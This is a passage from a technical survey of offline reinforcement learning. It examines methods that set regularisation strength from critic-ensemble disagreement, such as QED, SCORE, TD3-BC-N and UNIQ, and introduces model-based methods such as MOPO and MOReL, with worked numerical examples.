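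A variance argument gives a tighter bound. Let f = (Q₁ − Q₂)/α, and let π_t be proportional to π₂ exp(tf), so that t = 0 gives π₂ and t = 1 gives π₁. The KL divergence is then the integral from 0 to 1 of t times the variance of f under π_t. Since f lies between −κ and κ, this variance is at most κ², and the divergence is at most κ²/2. For κ = 1, the bound falls from 2 to 0.5.

A proportional rule need not keep α high forever. Hussing and colleagues also consider two runs that repeatedly apply exact Bellman updates with a shared α set by this rule. The largest difference between the runs shrinks by a factor of γ in each round, and the values end up within

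γ α_min log|A| / (1 − γ)

of the optimal ones, where α_min is a lower limit on α and |A| is the number of actions. With ten actions, α_min = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is about 2.3. However, an exact update needs the true consequences of every action. An offline dataset lacks them for unsupported actions, so disagreement about those actions may never vanish.

### QED

Someone training a single policy has no second run to compare it with. Hussing and colleagues' algorithm, Q-value Expectile Disagreement (QED), uses the two critics within one run instead. At each state, it draws eight actions from the current policy, measures the absolute gap between the critics at each action, and combines the eight gaps into one number, G. It then sets

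α(s) = G/(kd), limited to the range from α_min to 0.2,

where d is the number of action dimensions and k is a tunable constant. The product kd plays the role of κ, so the permitted divergence grows with the number of dimensions. The lower limit α_min is the strength that SAC would choose through its usual tuning.

The theorem requires the largest gap over all actions, but searching for it would lead to actions absent from the critics' training data, where the gap may be mostly extrapolation error. QED therefore measures gaps only for actions the policy might take and combines them with an upper expectile. An expectile at level 0.9 is the number at which 0.9 times the total excess of the gaps above it equals 0.1 times the total shortfall of the gaps below it. For seven gaps of 0.1 and one of 1, the mean is 0.21, the expectile is 0.61 and the maximum is 1. The expectile thus gives large gaps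 more weight than the mean does, but the largest gap alone does not determine α.

Hussing and colleagues added QED to two online algorithms: a version of SAC, and MAD-SAC, which also trains its critics on data generated by a learned model. They trained each on 18 simulated control tasks with ten random seeds. The KL divergence between runs fell by about two orders of magnitude, and with a suitable k the return stayed about the same. At the strictest settings, the return fell by roughly 5% for MAD-SAC and by more than 10% for SAC. The variance of returns between runs fell by up to half for MAD-SAC but did not fall for SAC. Constant values of α also made MAD-SAC's runs more similar, but at the lowest divergence the mean return was about 7% lower than with QED.

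Wider action distributions could explain part of the fall in KL divergence. Two Gaussians whose means differ by 0.1 have a divergence of 0.5 if their standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.005 if it is 1. Hussing and colleagues also measured the distance between the actions that different runs took, which also fell, so the policies did become more similar.

Hussing and colleagues tested whether two critics in one run can substitute for separate runs by comparing the gap between the critics early in training with the spread of Q-values across seeds. The relationship had an R² of 0.77 over the 18 tasks. This suggests that the gap can predict which tasks separate runs will disagree on, but part of the correlation may come from differences in the size of the values between tasks, since both measures tend to grow with it. The comparison also used average Q-values, which include offsets that don't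 affect the choice of action, so it doesn't establish that the gap can show in which states two runs would choose different actions.

QED's uniform reference would be dangerous offline. In a demonstration by Hussing and colleagues, actions ranged from −5 to 5, the reward had peaks at −2 and 2, and the data covered only actions between −3 and 0. No further data was collected. With α at 0.1, the policy learned the peak at −2. With α at 0.15, it spread over the whole range, the critic's estimates diverged, and the policy drifted away from the true rewards. A large α pulls the policy towards its reference, so it protects against actions outside the data only if the reference favours actions the data covers.

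### Consistent policies can still be bad

Theorem 4.1 limits how much two policies differ, but does not guarantee a good return from either. Hussing and colleagues point out that an algorithm that always outputs the same policy is perfectly consistent. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that very strong regularisation can make the learning problem trivial, because the reference policy may already meet the required accuracy without any offline data.

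Staying close to the data does not guarantee a good return either. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined this with CQL, whose penalty lowers the values of actions not in the data. The penalty weight that kept the policy closest to the data did not necessarily give the highest task success. When the penalty was too large, the critic became worse at distinguishing between actions, including between those the data supported and those it did not.

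### One strength per state or a penalty per action?

A problem with one state and three actions shows how the two approaches differ. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization*, use behaviour probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and true values of 1.0, 0.95 and −6. The third action is both rare and bad. Suppose that two critics overestimate it by different amounts:

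| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour probability | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| True value | 1.0 | 0.95 | −6.0 |
| First critic | 1.0 | 0.95 | 6.0 |
| Second critic | 1.1 | 0.95 | 2.0 |
| Mean of the critics | 1.05 | 0.95 | 4.0 |
| Disagreement | 0.1 | 0 | 4.0 |

With κ = 1, the theorem's rule sets α to 4, the largest disagreement. The next table compares this rule with two alternatives that fix α at 0.5, one of which first subtracts each action's disagreement from its mean.

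| Method | α | Probability of action 3 | True value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | – | 1% | 0.91 |
| Mean critic, fixed strength | 0.5 | 80% | −4.6 |
| Mean critic, strength set by disagreement | 4 | 2% | 0.83 |
| Mean minus disagreement, fixed strength | 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.97 |

Raising α to 4 prevents most of the damage, but the resulting policy is still worse than imitating the data, because dividing every score in the state by the same α cannot change their order. The mean critic ranks the bad action highest, so any finite α gives that action more than its original 1%. In this example, the true value falls steadily as α decreases, so no α makes the mean-critic policy better than the behaviour policy. Subtracting disagreement lowers the bad action's score from 4 to 0, below the scores of the other two actions.

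The theorem's bound holds here. At α = 0.5, separate policies trained on the two critics would give the bad action probabilities of 99.6% and 6.4%, and the KL divergence from the first to the second is about 2.7. At α = 4, the probabilities are 3.4% and 1.3%, and the divergence is about 0.013, far below the guaranteed limit of 2. The policies are very similar at this setting, but their true values are 0.74 and 0.89, both lower than the behaviour policy's 0.91.

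Using one regularisation strength per state also means that uncertainty about one action increases regularisation for all the others. Suppose the second action were really worth 3 and both critics predicted this correctly. With α = 4, the policy would choose it only about 51% of the time, because the critics disagree about the third action. Subtracting each action's disagreement from its value estimate, with α = 0.5, would raise this to about 98%.

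The size of the penalty matters, however. Taking the minimum of the two critics subtracts only half their disagreement, which leaves the bad action with a score of 2. At α = 0.5, the policy then takes that action 7.2% of the time and has a true value of 0.48, which is lower than with the higher per-state strength. Zhu and colleagues report the same two figures for KL regularisation when a single critic values the bad action at 2. The penalty must be at least about 0.76 times the disagreement for the bad action to rank last.

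Oren and colleagues' per-action strength falls between these approaches. Suppose α₀ = 0.5, τ = 0.5, the behaviour policy is the reference, and half the gap serves as each action's standard error. The bad action's estimated advantage then shrinks from 2.96 to 0.18. The policy takes that action with probability 1.5% and has a true value of 0.88. Shrinking a positive advantage can't make it negative, so the policy still takes the bad action more often than the behaviour policy does.

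Oren and colleagues found that their method outperformed lower confidence bounds in small grid environments. In that test, they calculated exact values and added new, independent, zero-mean noise at every iteration, so an action overestimated in one iteration might well be underestimated in the next. Offline critics train on the same data throughout, so their overestimates can persist. Subtracting uncertainty is more useful in that case, and *Entropy-regularized Diffusion Policy with Q-Ensembles for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains its policy on the ensemble's mean minus its standard deviation.

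Neither approach helps if the critics share the same overestimate. If both predicted 6 for the bad action, the largest disagreement in the state would be 0.1. The theorem's rule would lower α to 0.1, and the policy derived from each critic would choose the bad action almost every time. The two policies would be nearly identical, as the theorem guarantees, but their true value would be close to −6.

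The choice between a strength per state and a penalty per action can depend on how the code calculates gradients. Suppose α is proportional to the disagreement D(a) at the policy's own action, and the actor's loss includes the penalty αd(a), where d(a) is the squared distance from the recorded action. If the code treats α as a constant, the gradient of the penalty contains only D(a)d′(a), which pulls the policy towards the recorded action. If the code also differentiates α, the gradient gains the term D′(a)d(a), which moves the policy towards actions on which the critics agree. This makes the rule partly a penalty per action, but the actor can then lower its penalty by finding actions where the critics agree by chance.

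### How the strength affects disagreement

When a rule scores the policy's own actions, changing α also changes the disagreement that determines the next α. In the three-action problem, suppose both critics stay fixed and α is set to the 0.9 expectile of their disagreement over the policy's own choices, as in QED, but with the behaviour policy as the reference and κ = 1. The policy starts as the behaviour policy, which takes the bad action so rarely that the expectile is only 0.39. With α at 0.39, the policy takes the bad action 96% of the time. The expectile then rises to almost 4, and the next policy takes the bad action 2% of the time. If the policy fully adjusts after each change, α ends up alternating between about 0.8 and 3.2.

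With small enough steps, the process settles at an α of about 1.6. The policy then takes the bad action 6.4% of the time, and its true value is 0.53, compared with 0.83 when α depends on the largest disagreement over all actions. If disagreement were estimated from eight actions drawn from the behaviour policy, the sample would miss the bad action about 92% of the time, so the estimate would usually be close to zero.

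In real training, the critics change too. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* splits the variance of the critic's targets into a part that would remain under the behaviour policy and a part due to the actor choosing different actions in the next state. The second part can grow as the actor moves away from the data. Keeping the actor closer to the data therefore makes the targets less noisy, which should also reduce disagreement between critics.

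Some of this fall in disagreement is informative, because the data determine a policy's value more precisely when it is close to the behaviour policy. But low disagreement only suggests that the data support the current policy well, and they may not support a less constrained one. If the rule responds by lowering α, the policy moves back towards actions whose values are uncertain. Disagreement will then rise and raise α again only if the critics make different errors on those actions. If they share the same overestimate, α stays low.

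*Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the variance of an ensemble to decide how much to rely on behavioural cloning. During online fine-tuning, new data lowered the variance, and the method gradually relied less on cloning. Offline training has no new data to lower the variance in this way. The paper also found that narrow expert data for Hopper made the critics overconfident outside that data.

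In TD3+BC, the same actor chooses the actions to execute and, through a slowly updated copy, supplies the next-state actions for the critics' targets. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that these two roles may need different regularisation strengths, because an update that improves the executed policy can also make the critics' targets less stable. Its method learns a separate strength for each role, using local improvement as the criterion for updates to the executed policy and target stability as the criterion for updates to the policy used in the targets. With a separate, more strongly regularised policy for the targets, weakening the executed policy's regularisation would no longer feed extrapolated values back into the critics.

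Another option is to score a fixed set of actions in each state, such as the recorded action and several small variations of it. Tightening the policy would then no longer lower the score by changing which actions the rule examines, though the score could still change as the critics train. The fixed set would have to include the kinds of actions a less constrained actor would choose, which are hard to know before training that actor.

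## Which algorithms adapt the strength to disagreement, and what do they gain?

Few offline algorithms calculate α from disagreement as directly as QED does. Most use an ensemble to lower value estimates and set the strength of behavioural cloning by some other rule, such as a constant or a schedule. When such an algorithm scores well, the cause may be the ensemble, the cloning or the way the strength adapts, and a comparison with an older algorithm that lacks all three cannot separate their effects.

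### Ensembles with a cloning penalty

Deng, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *SCORE*, combined five critics with a cloning penalty that weakens during training. They argue that critics are too inaccurate at first to measure epistemic uncertainty, so something else must keep the policy near the data until they improve. Each critic trains towards its own target,

yᵢ = r + γ[Qᵢ(s′, a′) − b u(s′, a′)] − b u(s, a),

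where u is the standard deviation of the five estimates and b is a fixed coefficient. A value of 0.2 worked on all their locomotion datasets. That looks small, but the penalty recurs at every step. On an endless path with constant u, it adds up to b u(1 + γ)/(1 − γ), or about 40u at γ = 0.99.

The actor maximises the lowest of the five estimates minus α(π(s) − a)², and α is multiplied by a constant factor every 10,000 updates. Over a million updates, a factor of 0.98 leaves 13% of the initial α, and a factor of 0.96 leaves 1.7%. Deng and colleagues preferred faster decay for poorer data. The schedule therefore depends on the number of updates and on someone's judgement of the data, and it would be the same even if the critics' estimates never came to agree.

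SCORE averaged 76.1 over 15 D4RL locomotion datasets with five seeds each, compared with 70.5 for CQL and 68.1 for TD3+BC. Removing the disagreement penalty made training unstable, and value estimates sometimes exploded. Removing the cloning term hurt performance most on the medium datasets, which come from a single policy. On the more varied medium-replay datasets, final scores were similar with and without the cloning term.

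*Balancing policy constraint and ensemble size in uncertainty-based offline reinforcement learning* (Beeson and Montana, 2023) keeps α constant and studies how many critics an algorithm needs once it has a cloning term. Its TD3-BC-N algorithm is TD3+BC with ten critics. After a million updates, TD3-BC-N averaged 96.6 over 12 locomotion datasets, compared with 97.8 for EDAC, 96.4 for SAC-N and 82.3 for TD3+BC. SAC-N needed up to 500 critics and three million updates, while TD3-BC-N took about as long to train as TD3+BC. With independent targets, TD3-BC-N averaged 85.5 on the antmaze tasks, slightly above MSG's 83.6.

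α was the same for every dataset from a given task, so setting it did not require knowing the quality of the data. But it still varied a thousandfold between tasks, from 0.01 for a ball in a maze to 10 for a robot hand turning a pen, even though the value estimates were normalised.

Another of their experiments suggests how much an adaptive rule could gain on these benchmarks. They chose α separately for each dataset by running the trained policies in the simulator. On the ten HalfCheetah and Hopper datasets, this raised TD3-BC-N's score by an average of 2.9 points compared with using one α per robot. The gain was 11.1 points on HalfCheetah-random and 6.7 on HalfCheetah-medium-replay, where the best α was zero, but the four datasets with expert behaviour showed no gain. Even a rule that chooses α well for each dataset would therefore add little here, though varying α between states could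 add more.

Beeson and Montana also found that a stronger constraint increases disagreement about actions far from the data. They trained critics on Hopper-medium-expert with different values of α and compared their estimates for 50,000 random actions. The standard deviation rose with an action's distance from the recorded one, more steeply when α was larger. They suggest that a constrained policy gives the critics less experience of unsupported actions. But the critics' loss contains only recorded actions whatever the policy does, so any such effect must come through the targets.

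This finding complicates the idea of scoring a fixed set of actions to keep the policy from influencing its own α. Suppose that disagreement at those actions is D₀ + cα, and that the rule sets α to k times disagreement. Solving for α gives

α = kD₀ / (1 − kc).

If kc is 0.5, the feedback doubles α. As kc approaches 1, α grows without limit and the policy ends up copying the actions in the data. With a smaller k, α settles, but at a value that partly reflects the rule's own effect on the critics. Beeson and Montana leave automatic tuning of α from such uncertainty measures to future work.

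### Cloning at random

Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Ensemble-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Behavior Cloning*, also added an ensemble to TD3+BC. In their algorithm, EABC, a Bernoulli random variable, which is either 0 or 1, controls the cloning term. The user sets the degree of cloning by specifying a confidence level for each dataset. According to Zheng (2025), in *SALE-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Q-Networks*, EABC estimates value as the ensemble's mean minus its standard deviation, so disagreement lowers the estimate.

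If the variable B equals 1 with probability p at each update, the actor's average objective is

E[Q − Bα(π(s) − a)²] = Q − pα(π(s) − a)².

The actor then follows the same gradient on average as with a constant strength of pα. For example, applying a penalty of strength 1 in a quarter of updates has the same average effect as a constant strength of 0.25. The random switching makes individual updates noisier but adds no information about which states the data cover. In their abstract, Wang and Zhang report low variance and strong performance on all the D4RL locomotion benchmarks but give no scores. EABC is adaptive in that a user can adjust it to a dataset.

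Zheng's own algorithm, EDTD7, has a cloning term that adapts in another sense. As written, its strength in each state is a constant times the absolute value of the lowest critic's estimate. When values are positive, disagreement lowers that estimate and so weakens the cloning, which is the wrong direction. For example, if the constant is 0.01 and the critics' average estimate is 100, the strength is 0.9 when the lowest critic predicts 90, but only 0.6 when it predicts 60. The lower estimate also makes the action less attractive, so the overall effect of disagreement may still be cautious. In tests with three seeds, removing the ensemble significantly reduced performance, which is evidence for the ensemble but not for this way of setting α.

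### A learned coefficient for each state

CURE comes closest to making α a function of disagreement. According to the abstract of *Bootstrap Ensemble Uncertainty for State-Adaptive Regularization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, CURE measures disagreement within a bootstrap ensemble of critics and feeds it to a network that outputs a coefficient for each state. The coefficient can multiply either a policy constraint or a penalty on the value estimates. The abstract reports improvements over baselines on D4RL, especially on mixed-quality data, but gives no scores.

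A network that outputs the coefficient α(s) needs a different training objective from the actor's, such as error on held-out records or a target distance from the data. If it were trained to maximise the actor's objective, Q(s, π(s)) − α(s)(π(s) − a)², the derivative with respect to α(s) would be −(π(s) − a)², which is never positive, so the network would learn to lower α(s) until the constraint was off. The choice of objective could matter as much as the disagreement signal.

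Going from TD3+BC to TD3-BC-N raised the average locomotion score by about 14 points without any adaptation. An adaptive method with many critics could get much of that gain over the original TD3+BC from its critics alone, so testing the coefficient network requires a baseline with the same critics and a constant coefficient.

### Switching policies after training

*Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* includes a comparison of this kind. The method trains two policies separately on the same data. One is TD3-N, which is TD3 with ten critics and no cloning term, and the other is a pure behavioural clone. Once training is over, both propose an action at every step, and the agent takes TD3-N's action if

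median Q(s, a_RL) − f σ(s, a_RL) ≥ median Q(s, a_BC).

Here a_RL is TD3-N's action, a_BC is the clone's action, σ is the standard deviation of the critics' estimates, and f is a multiplier. Suppose the median estimates are 105 for TD3-N's action and 100 for the clone's, and σ is 3. With f = 1, the penalised value of TD3-N's action is 102, which is still above 100, so the agent takes it. With f = 2, the penalised value is 99, so the agent takes the clone's action instead. In effect, α is either zero or infinite in each state.

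The multiplier depends on the dataset through

f = m(1 − exp(−c/σ_D)),

where m and c are constants and σ_D is the standard deviation of the recorded trajectories' returns, divided by the highest return. Narrow datasets have a small σ_D, which brings f close to its maximum, m. The paper calls σ_D aleatoric uncertainty, but it mostly measures how varied the recorded behaviour is. A mixture of good and bad policies gives a large σ_D even if nothing in the environment is random.

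The experiments covered 12 D4RL locomotion datasets with five seeds each and the same settings throughout. The table gives the average score for each dataset type. Its last column is Beeson and Montana's TD3-BC-N.

| Datasets | Clone alone | TD3-N alone | TD3-N with switching | TD3-BC-N, constant α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and medium-replay (6) | 41.9 | 86.1 | 85.2 | 84.0 |
| Medium-expert (3) | 73.0 | 90.8 | 99.4 | 108.9 |
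| Expert (3) | 103.8 | 35.8 | 79.3 | 108.6 |
| All 12 | 65.2 | 74.7 | 87.2 | 96.4 |

TD3-N uses the same ten critics with and without switching, so the average gain of 12.5 points comes from switching, not the ensemble. Almost all of the gain comes from the six datasets with expert behaviour, where the critics alone often fail and the clone is a good alternative.

A much cruder rule, using the clone on the three expert datasets and TD3-N on the other nine, would have done better, with an average of 91.7. It requires knowing which data come from an expert, but it needs only one decision per dataset and doesn't use disagreement in individual states.

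Switching failed most clearly on Hopper-expert, where it scored 37.8, compared with 110.6 for the clone and 5.3 for TD3-N. The critics were overconfident outside this narrow dataset, so the switch's penalty was often too small to select the clone. The constant cloning penalty scored 112.2. One likely reason is that the cloning penalty acts during training and keeps unsupported actions out of the critics' targets, whereas the switch uses critics trained without this protection.

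The mazes provide better evidence that choosing between policies state by state helps. On the four medium and large antmaze datasets, the clone scored 0 every time and TD3-N scored between 0 and 8.3. Switching between them scored 63.3 and 71 on the medium mazes and 41 and 49.7 on the large ones. A rule that picks one of the two policies for a whole dataset could not have scored above 8.3. These results come from three seeds, and the experimenters had adjusted c for the mazes and replaced the spread of returns with the spread of trajectory lengths. TD3-BC-N scored higher, at 71 to 87 on the same four datasets, but it used an α chosen for each maze size.

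It is less clear how much of the gain depends on disagreement. One ablation fixed f at m/2 instead of calculating it from the returns. The score fell from 105.4 to 80.9 on Walker2d-expert and from 94.1 to 83.1 on HalfCheetah-expert, but changed by less than two points on the three datasets without expert behaviour. Part of the gain on expert data therefore came from calculating f from the dataset's returns. A constant closer to m might have recovered some of it, since f is close to m on narrow data. Setting f to zero would be more informative, because the agent would then compare the two medians and ignore disagreement.

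### Implicit Q-learning with a target likelihood

ACTIVE and UNIQ both build on implicit Q-learning (IQL), which trains a state-value network, V(s), alongside the critic. V(s) fits an upper expectile of the critic's estimates for the actions recorded in state s. If a state has two equally common recorded actions with values 0 and 10, the expectile at level τ is 10τ, so V(s) is 5 at τ = 0.5 and 9 at τ = 0.9. The critic's target is r + γV(s′), which involves no unrecorded action. The policy imitates the recorded actions with weights exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α), so α again sets how closely it follows the data.

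Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *ACTIVE*, observed that a single V network can fit the initial errors in Q and pass them on to other states, even though the targets use only recorded data. Their method trains several V networks and puts the lowest estimate in the critic's target. The actor maximises Q at its own actions and pays a price α for making the recorded actions unlikely. After each update, α changes by

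η(H − average of log π(a|s)),

where η is a step size and H is a target for the average log-likelihood of the recorded actions. If the recorded actions are less likely than the target, α rises. If they are more likely, it falls.

This makes α depend on the policy's distance from the data, as in BEAR, and not on disagreement. Disagreement among the V networks also couldn't be used to assess an action proposed by the actor, because V takes only a state as input. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a good H is hard to estimate. If H is too high for the policy to reach, α keeps rising and the policy approaches imitation. As a safeguard, they give the better recorded actions more weight, so that in this case the policy mainly imitates those actions.

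They also give a theoretical reason why the ensemble should reduce overestimation. They show that, for very wide networks and a fixed policy, the spread of the V networks at initialisation adds a negative term, −B, to the estimate, with B ≥ 0. But this penalty can become a bonus for some actions, as with the shared targets that Ghasemipour and colleagues analysed. Chen and colleagues report that ACTIVE was more stable and reached better policies on D4RL than earlier IQL-style methods. These gains support using a value ensemble and controlling distance, but they are not evidence for basing α on disagreement.

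### UNIQ and its rescaled disagreement

Upadhyay's UNIQ does respond to disagreement in each state, but it adapts the expectile used to learn values, not a penalty on the policy. It trains three V networks at an expectile of 0.7, together with others at 0.5 and 0.9. Let σ(s) be the standard deviation of the three estimates at 0.7, and V̄(s) their mean. UNIQ holds out a fifth of the records and calculates the error

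|r + γV̄(s′) − V̄(s)|

for each of them. The 90th percentile of these errors, q, provides the scale for disagreement, and the result sets the expectile:

u(s) = σ(s)/q,

τ(s) = 0.5 + (τ_max − 0.5) / (1 + exp(5(u(s) − 1))).

With τ_max = 0.9, the expectile is about 0.90 where the networks agree completely, 0.70 where u = 1, and 0.50 where u = 2. In the example with two recorded actions worth 0 and 10, these expectiles would give V(s) values of 9, 7 and 5. UNIQ also subtracts κσ(s′) from the next state's value in the critic's target, where κ is a fixed weight.

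Taking a percentile of held-out errors in this way is called split conformal prediction. If a new record comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, its error will be at most q with at least 90% probability. The guarantee applies to the errors, not the disagreement, so Upadhyay describes q as a global scale factor that guarantees nothing about any single state. Dividing by q removes the effect of reward scale, but q also includes randomness in outcomes and differences between recorded actions, which more data would not remove. The same disagreement would therefore lead to less caution in a noisier environment.

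The rule is also least conservative early in training, when large errors keep u close to zero and τ close to its maximum. Upadhyay reports that q settles after about 300,000 updates. SCORE instead applies its strongest constraint early, when the estimates are least accurate.

Lowering the expectile in a state does not bring the policy closer to the data there. UNIQ weights each recorded action by exp(3(Q(s, a) − V(s))), which corresponds to α = 1/3 in every state. Lowering V(s) by 1 multiplies the weight of every action in that state by about 20, but the ratios between the weights stay the same, so the policy's relative probabilities for those actions do not change. The expectile can change these relative probabilities only indirectly, because a lower V for one state reduces the critic's estimates for actions that lead to it.

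The paper gives two versions of the algorithm, and only the one in the appendix has this indirect route. In the main text, the critic's target uses V networks with fixed expectiles, and τ(s) affects only a separate network that calculates the imitation weights. τ(s) can therefore change how much each state counts in training but not the values that spread between states. In the appendix, UNIQ multiplies each network's expectile by τ(s). Networks with an expectile of 0.7 then train at expectiles between 0.35 and 0.63, which lowers the critic's targets in uncertain states.

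UNIQ averaged 85.2 on nine D4RL locomotion datasets with three seeds each, compared with 81.6 for IQL, 89.7 for ReBRAC (a tuned method with fixed strengths) and 92.9 for EDAC. It beat IQL on all nine datasets, by margins from 0.1 on HalfCheetah-medium-expert to 8.1 on Hopper-medium. The other methods' scores come from earlier publications, and UNIQ differs from IQL in its ensemble and penalty κ as well as its adaptive expectile.

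Upadhyay's ablations vary these parts on four datasets, with a single seed.

| Version | HalfCheetah-medium | Hopper-medium | Hopper-medium-replay | Walker2d-medium | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full UNIQ, κ chosen per dataset | 45.8 | 54.9 | 59.3 | 77.4 | 59.4 |
| Full UNIQ, κ = 1 | 45.8 | 54.9 | 13.7 | 77.4 | 48.0 |
| No rescaling by q, κ = 1 | 44.8 | 47.7 | 16.1 | 72.3 | 45.2 |
| Constant expectile, κ = 1 | 45.3 | 47.9 | 31.5 | 71.5 | 49.1 |
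| Adaptive expectile, κ = 0 | 44.7 | 45.4 | 58.1 | 82.5 | 57.7 |
| One network per expectile, so no disagreement | 45.0 | 59.1 | 57.1 | 75.0 | 59.1 |

Upadhyay cites the drop on Hopper-medium-replay from 59.3 with rescaling to 16.1 without it as evidence that the rescaling is critical, but κ also changed between the two runs, from 0 to 1. With κ = 1 in both, the score was slightly lower with rescaling (13.7) than without it (16.1). Over all four datasets, rescaling added about 2.7 points at κ = 1.

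The adaptive expectile fares no better. At κ = 1, a constant expectile averaged about one point more than the adaptive one. It did worse on three of the four datasets, but its higher score on Hopper-medium-replay raised the average. With one network per expectile, disagreement is always zero, so both the adaptation and the penalty disappear. That version averaged 59.1, almost the same as full UNIQ. Upadhyay regards this as an artefact of the chosen κ and datasets.

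Differences of a few points mean little in these runs. The paper lists the setting with an adaptive expectile and κ = 0 twice, with scores of 82.5 and 74.7 on Walker2d-medium. The ablations are also far from the main results, where UNIQ averaged 101.6 over three seeds on Hopper-medium-replay. If the ablation's score of 59.3 came from one of those seeds, the other two would have to average about 123, well above every Hopper score in the paper. The ablations must therefore have used different settings or shorter training, so they may not explain the main results.

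The weight κ still depends on the dataset. For the main results, Upadhyay set it to 0 on Hopper-medium-replay and HalfCheetah-medium-expert, and to 0.5 on the other seven datasets. According to the paper, this choice was based on returns in the held-out records and did not require running the policy. But those returns come from the behaviour policy and do not change with κ, so they cannot be used to rank values of κ without a separate method for estimating how a new policy would perform. Upadhyay names automatic selection of κ as the next step.

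### Separating adaptation from the ensemble

Policy switching and UNIQ's ablations each compare versions of a single algorithm. The switching experiment holds the critics fixed and uses a baseline with no cloning. It shows that disagreement, combined with a statistic of the dataset, can help decide when to imitate, but a constant cloning penalty with the same number of critics did better on average. UNIQ's comparison at κ = 1 is closer to a test of adaptation itself, since only the expectile rule changes, but one seed per dataset is too few to detect a small gain or loss.

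A stricter test would keep the critics, their targets and the average strength the same, and change only which states get a high strength. One could calculate α for each state in a training batch and then shuffle the values among the states. The shuffled version would have the same average α and spread at every stage of training, but a state's α would no longer depend on the disagreement there. If it scored as well as the original, the benefit would come from the schedule or the average strength, and a constant or a simple decay like SCORE's could replace the rule. The test would also need a comparison with a constant α, tuned with as many trial runs as the adaptive rule's settings.

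The range of tasks is also narrow, since all the results for these algorithms come from D4RL, mostly from the same three simulated robots, with some from mazes and a robot hand. Li and colleagues also used OGBench, but their rule adapted the pessimism of the value targets, not the strength of cloning. In the locomotion tasks, the same action in the same state always leads to the same result, so these benchmarks hardly test whether a rule can distinguish an action poorly covered by the data from one with random outcomes, which a hospital or a trading firm would need it to do.

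## What if the disagreement is between learned environment models?

The algorithms in the previous sections estimate values directly from recorded steps. Model-based methods first train a model to predict what the environment will do next, then train the policy on steps simulated by that model. In an ensemble of such models, the disagreement is about the next state instead of the total future reward.

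### Practising inside a learned model

An environment model predicts the next state and reward from a state and an action. Most offline methods train several networks to do this. Network i outputs a Gaussian with mean μᵢ(s, a) and covariance Σᵢ(s, a), so it predicts both an outcome and how noisy that outcome is.

Training the policy then follows a loop borrowed from MBPO, an online algorithm:

1. Starting from recorded states, the current policy acts in the model for k steps. Each such sequence is called a rollout.
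2. An actor-critic algorithm, usually SAC, trains on a mixture of rollouts and recorded data.

The policy can therefore try an action that isn't in the dataset and receive a predicted outcome, and the critic can train on both. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) found in *MOPO* that plain MBPO did much better than SAC on two offline tasks, even with a single model and no protection against that model's errors.

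### Model exploitation

Because the policy learns from predicted rewards, it moves towards behaviour whose reward the model overestimates. Suppose a walking robot falls if it leans forward more than 30°, but the data contain no lean above 20°. Within the data, leaning further makes the robot faster, so the model may predict that a 40° lean is faster still. A policy trained in this model learns to lean 40° because the predicted return is high, and the real robot falls. This is called model exploitation, and it is similar to the overoptimisation that occurs with learned reward models.

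Small errors can also accumulate over a rollout because each prediction is the input to the next. Suppose every prediction adds an error of 0.01, and the dynamics multiply any existing error by L at each step. The table gives the total error.

| L | After 5 steps | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 11.6 |

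The prediction error stays small indefinitely if the dynamics are stable, but soon makes the prediction useless if they are unstable. This is the usual reason for keeping the rollout length k at about 1 to 5 steps, although a full episode may last hundreds.

Yu and colleagues use an exact formula for how prediction errors affect the return. Let V be the true value function of a policy π, and let G(s, a) be the average of V over the model's predicted next states minus its average over the real next states. Then

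model return − true return = γ Σ γᵗ E[G(sₜ, aₜ)],

where the expectation follows π's path in the model. To see why, imagine taking the first j transitions from the model and the rest from the real environment. Increasing j by one replaces a single real transition with a predicted one, which changes the return by γ^(j+1) E[G(sⱼ, aⱼ)]. Adding up these changes takes the return from the true one to the model's.

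If G is only 0.1 at every step, the model overestimates the return by 9.9 at γ = 0.99. Only errors on the policy's own path enter the formula, but exploitation is possible because training moves that path towards places where G is positive.

### MOPO's penalty on the reward

MOPO subtracts a penalty from the model's reward,

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a),

where u(s, a) is an uncertainty score. Here a larger λ means more caution, unlike the λ in TD3+BC.

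The theory requires u to be at least the distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no value exceeds 1/(1 − γ), so |G| is at most u/(1 − γ) when the distance is total variation. Setting λ = γ/(1 − γ) then makes the penalised return a lower bound on the true return of every policy.

Let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalised return, and let U(π) be the discounted sum of u along the path of any other policy π in the model. Then

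true(π̂) ≥ penalised(π̂) ≥ penalised(π) ≥ true(π) − 2λU(π).

The last step includes λU(π) twice, once for the penalty and once because the model may underestimate π. The result resembles the guarantee for pessimistic value iteration, except that the trajectory is generated in the learned model instead of the real environment.

At γ = 0.99, this λ is 99, so a distance of 0.01 would cancel almost the whole reward for a step. Yu and colleagues also give a version that uses the size of the prediction error, but it requires knowing how sharply the value function can change between nearby states. In practice, MOPO replaces the bound with a heuristic score and tunes λ, so the guarantee no longer applies.

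### MOReL's halt state

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, divide state-action pairs into known and unknown ones. A pair is known if one can guarantee that the model's total variation error there is at most some tolerance ε. Taking an unknown action sends the policy to an artificial state, HALT, which it can never leave and where every step gives a reward of −κ:

- if (s, a) is unknown, or s is HALT, the next state is HALT;
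- otherwise, the next state comes from the model.

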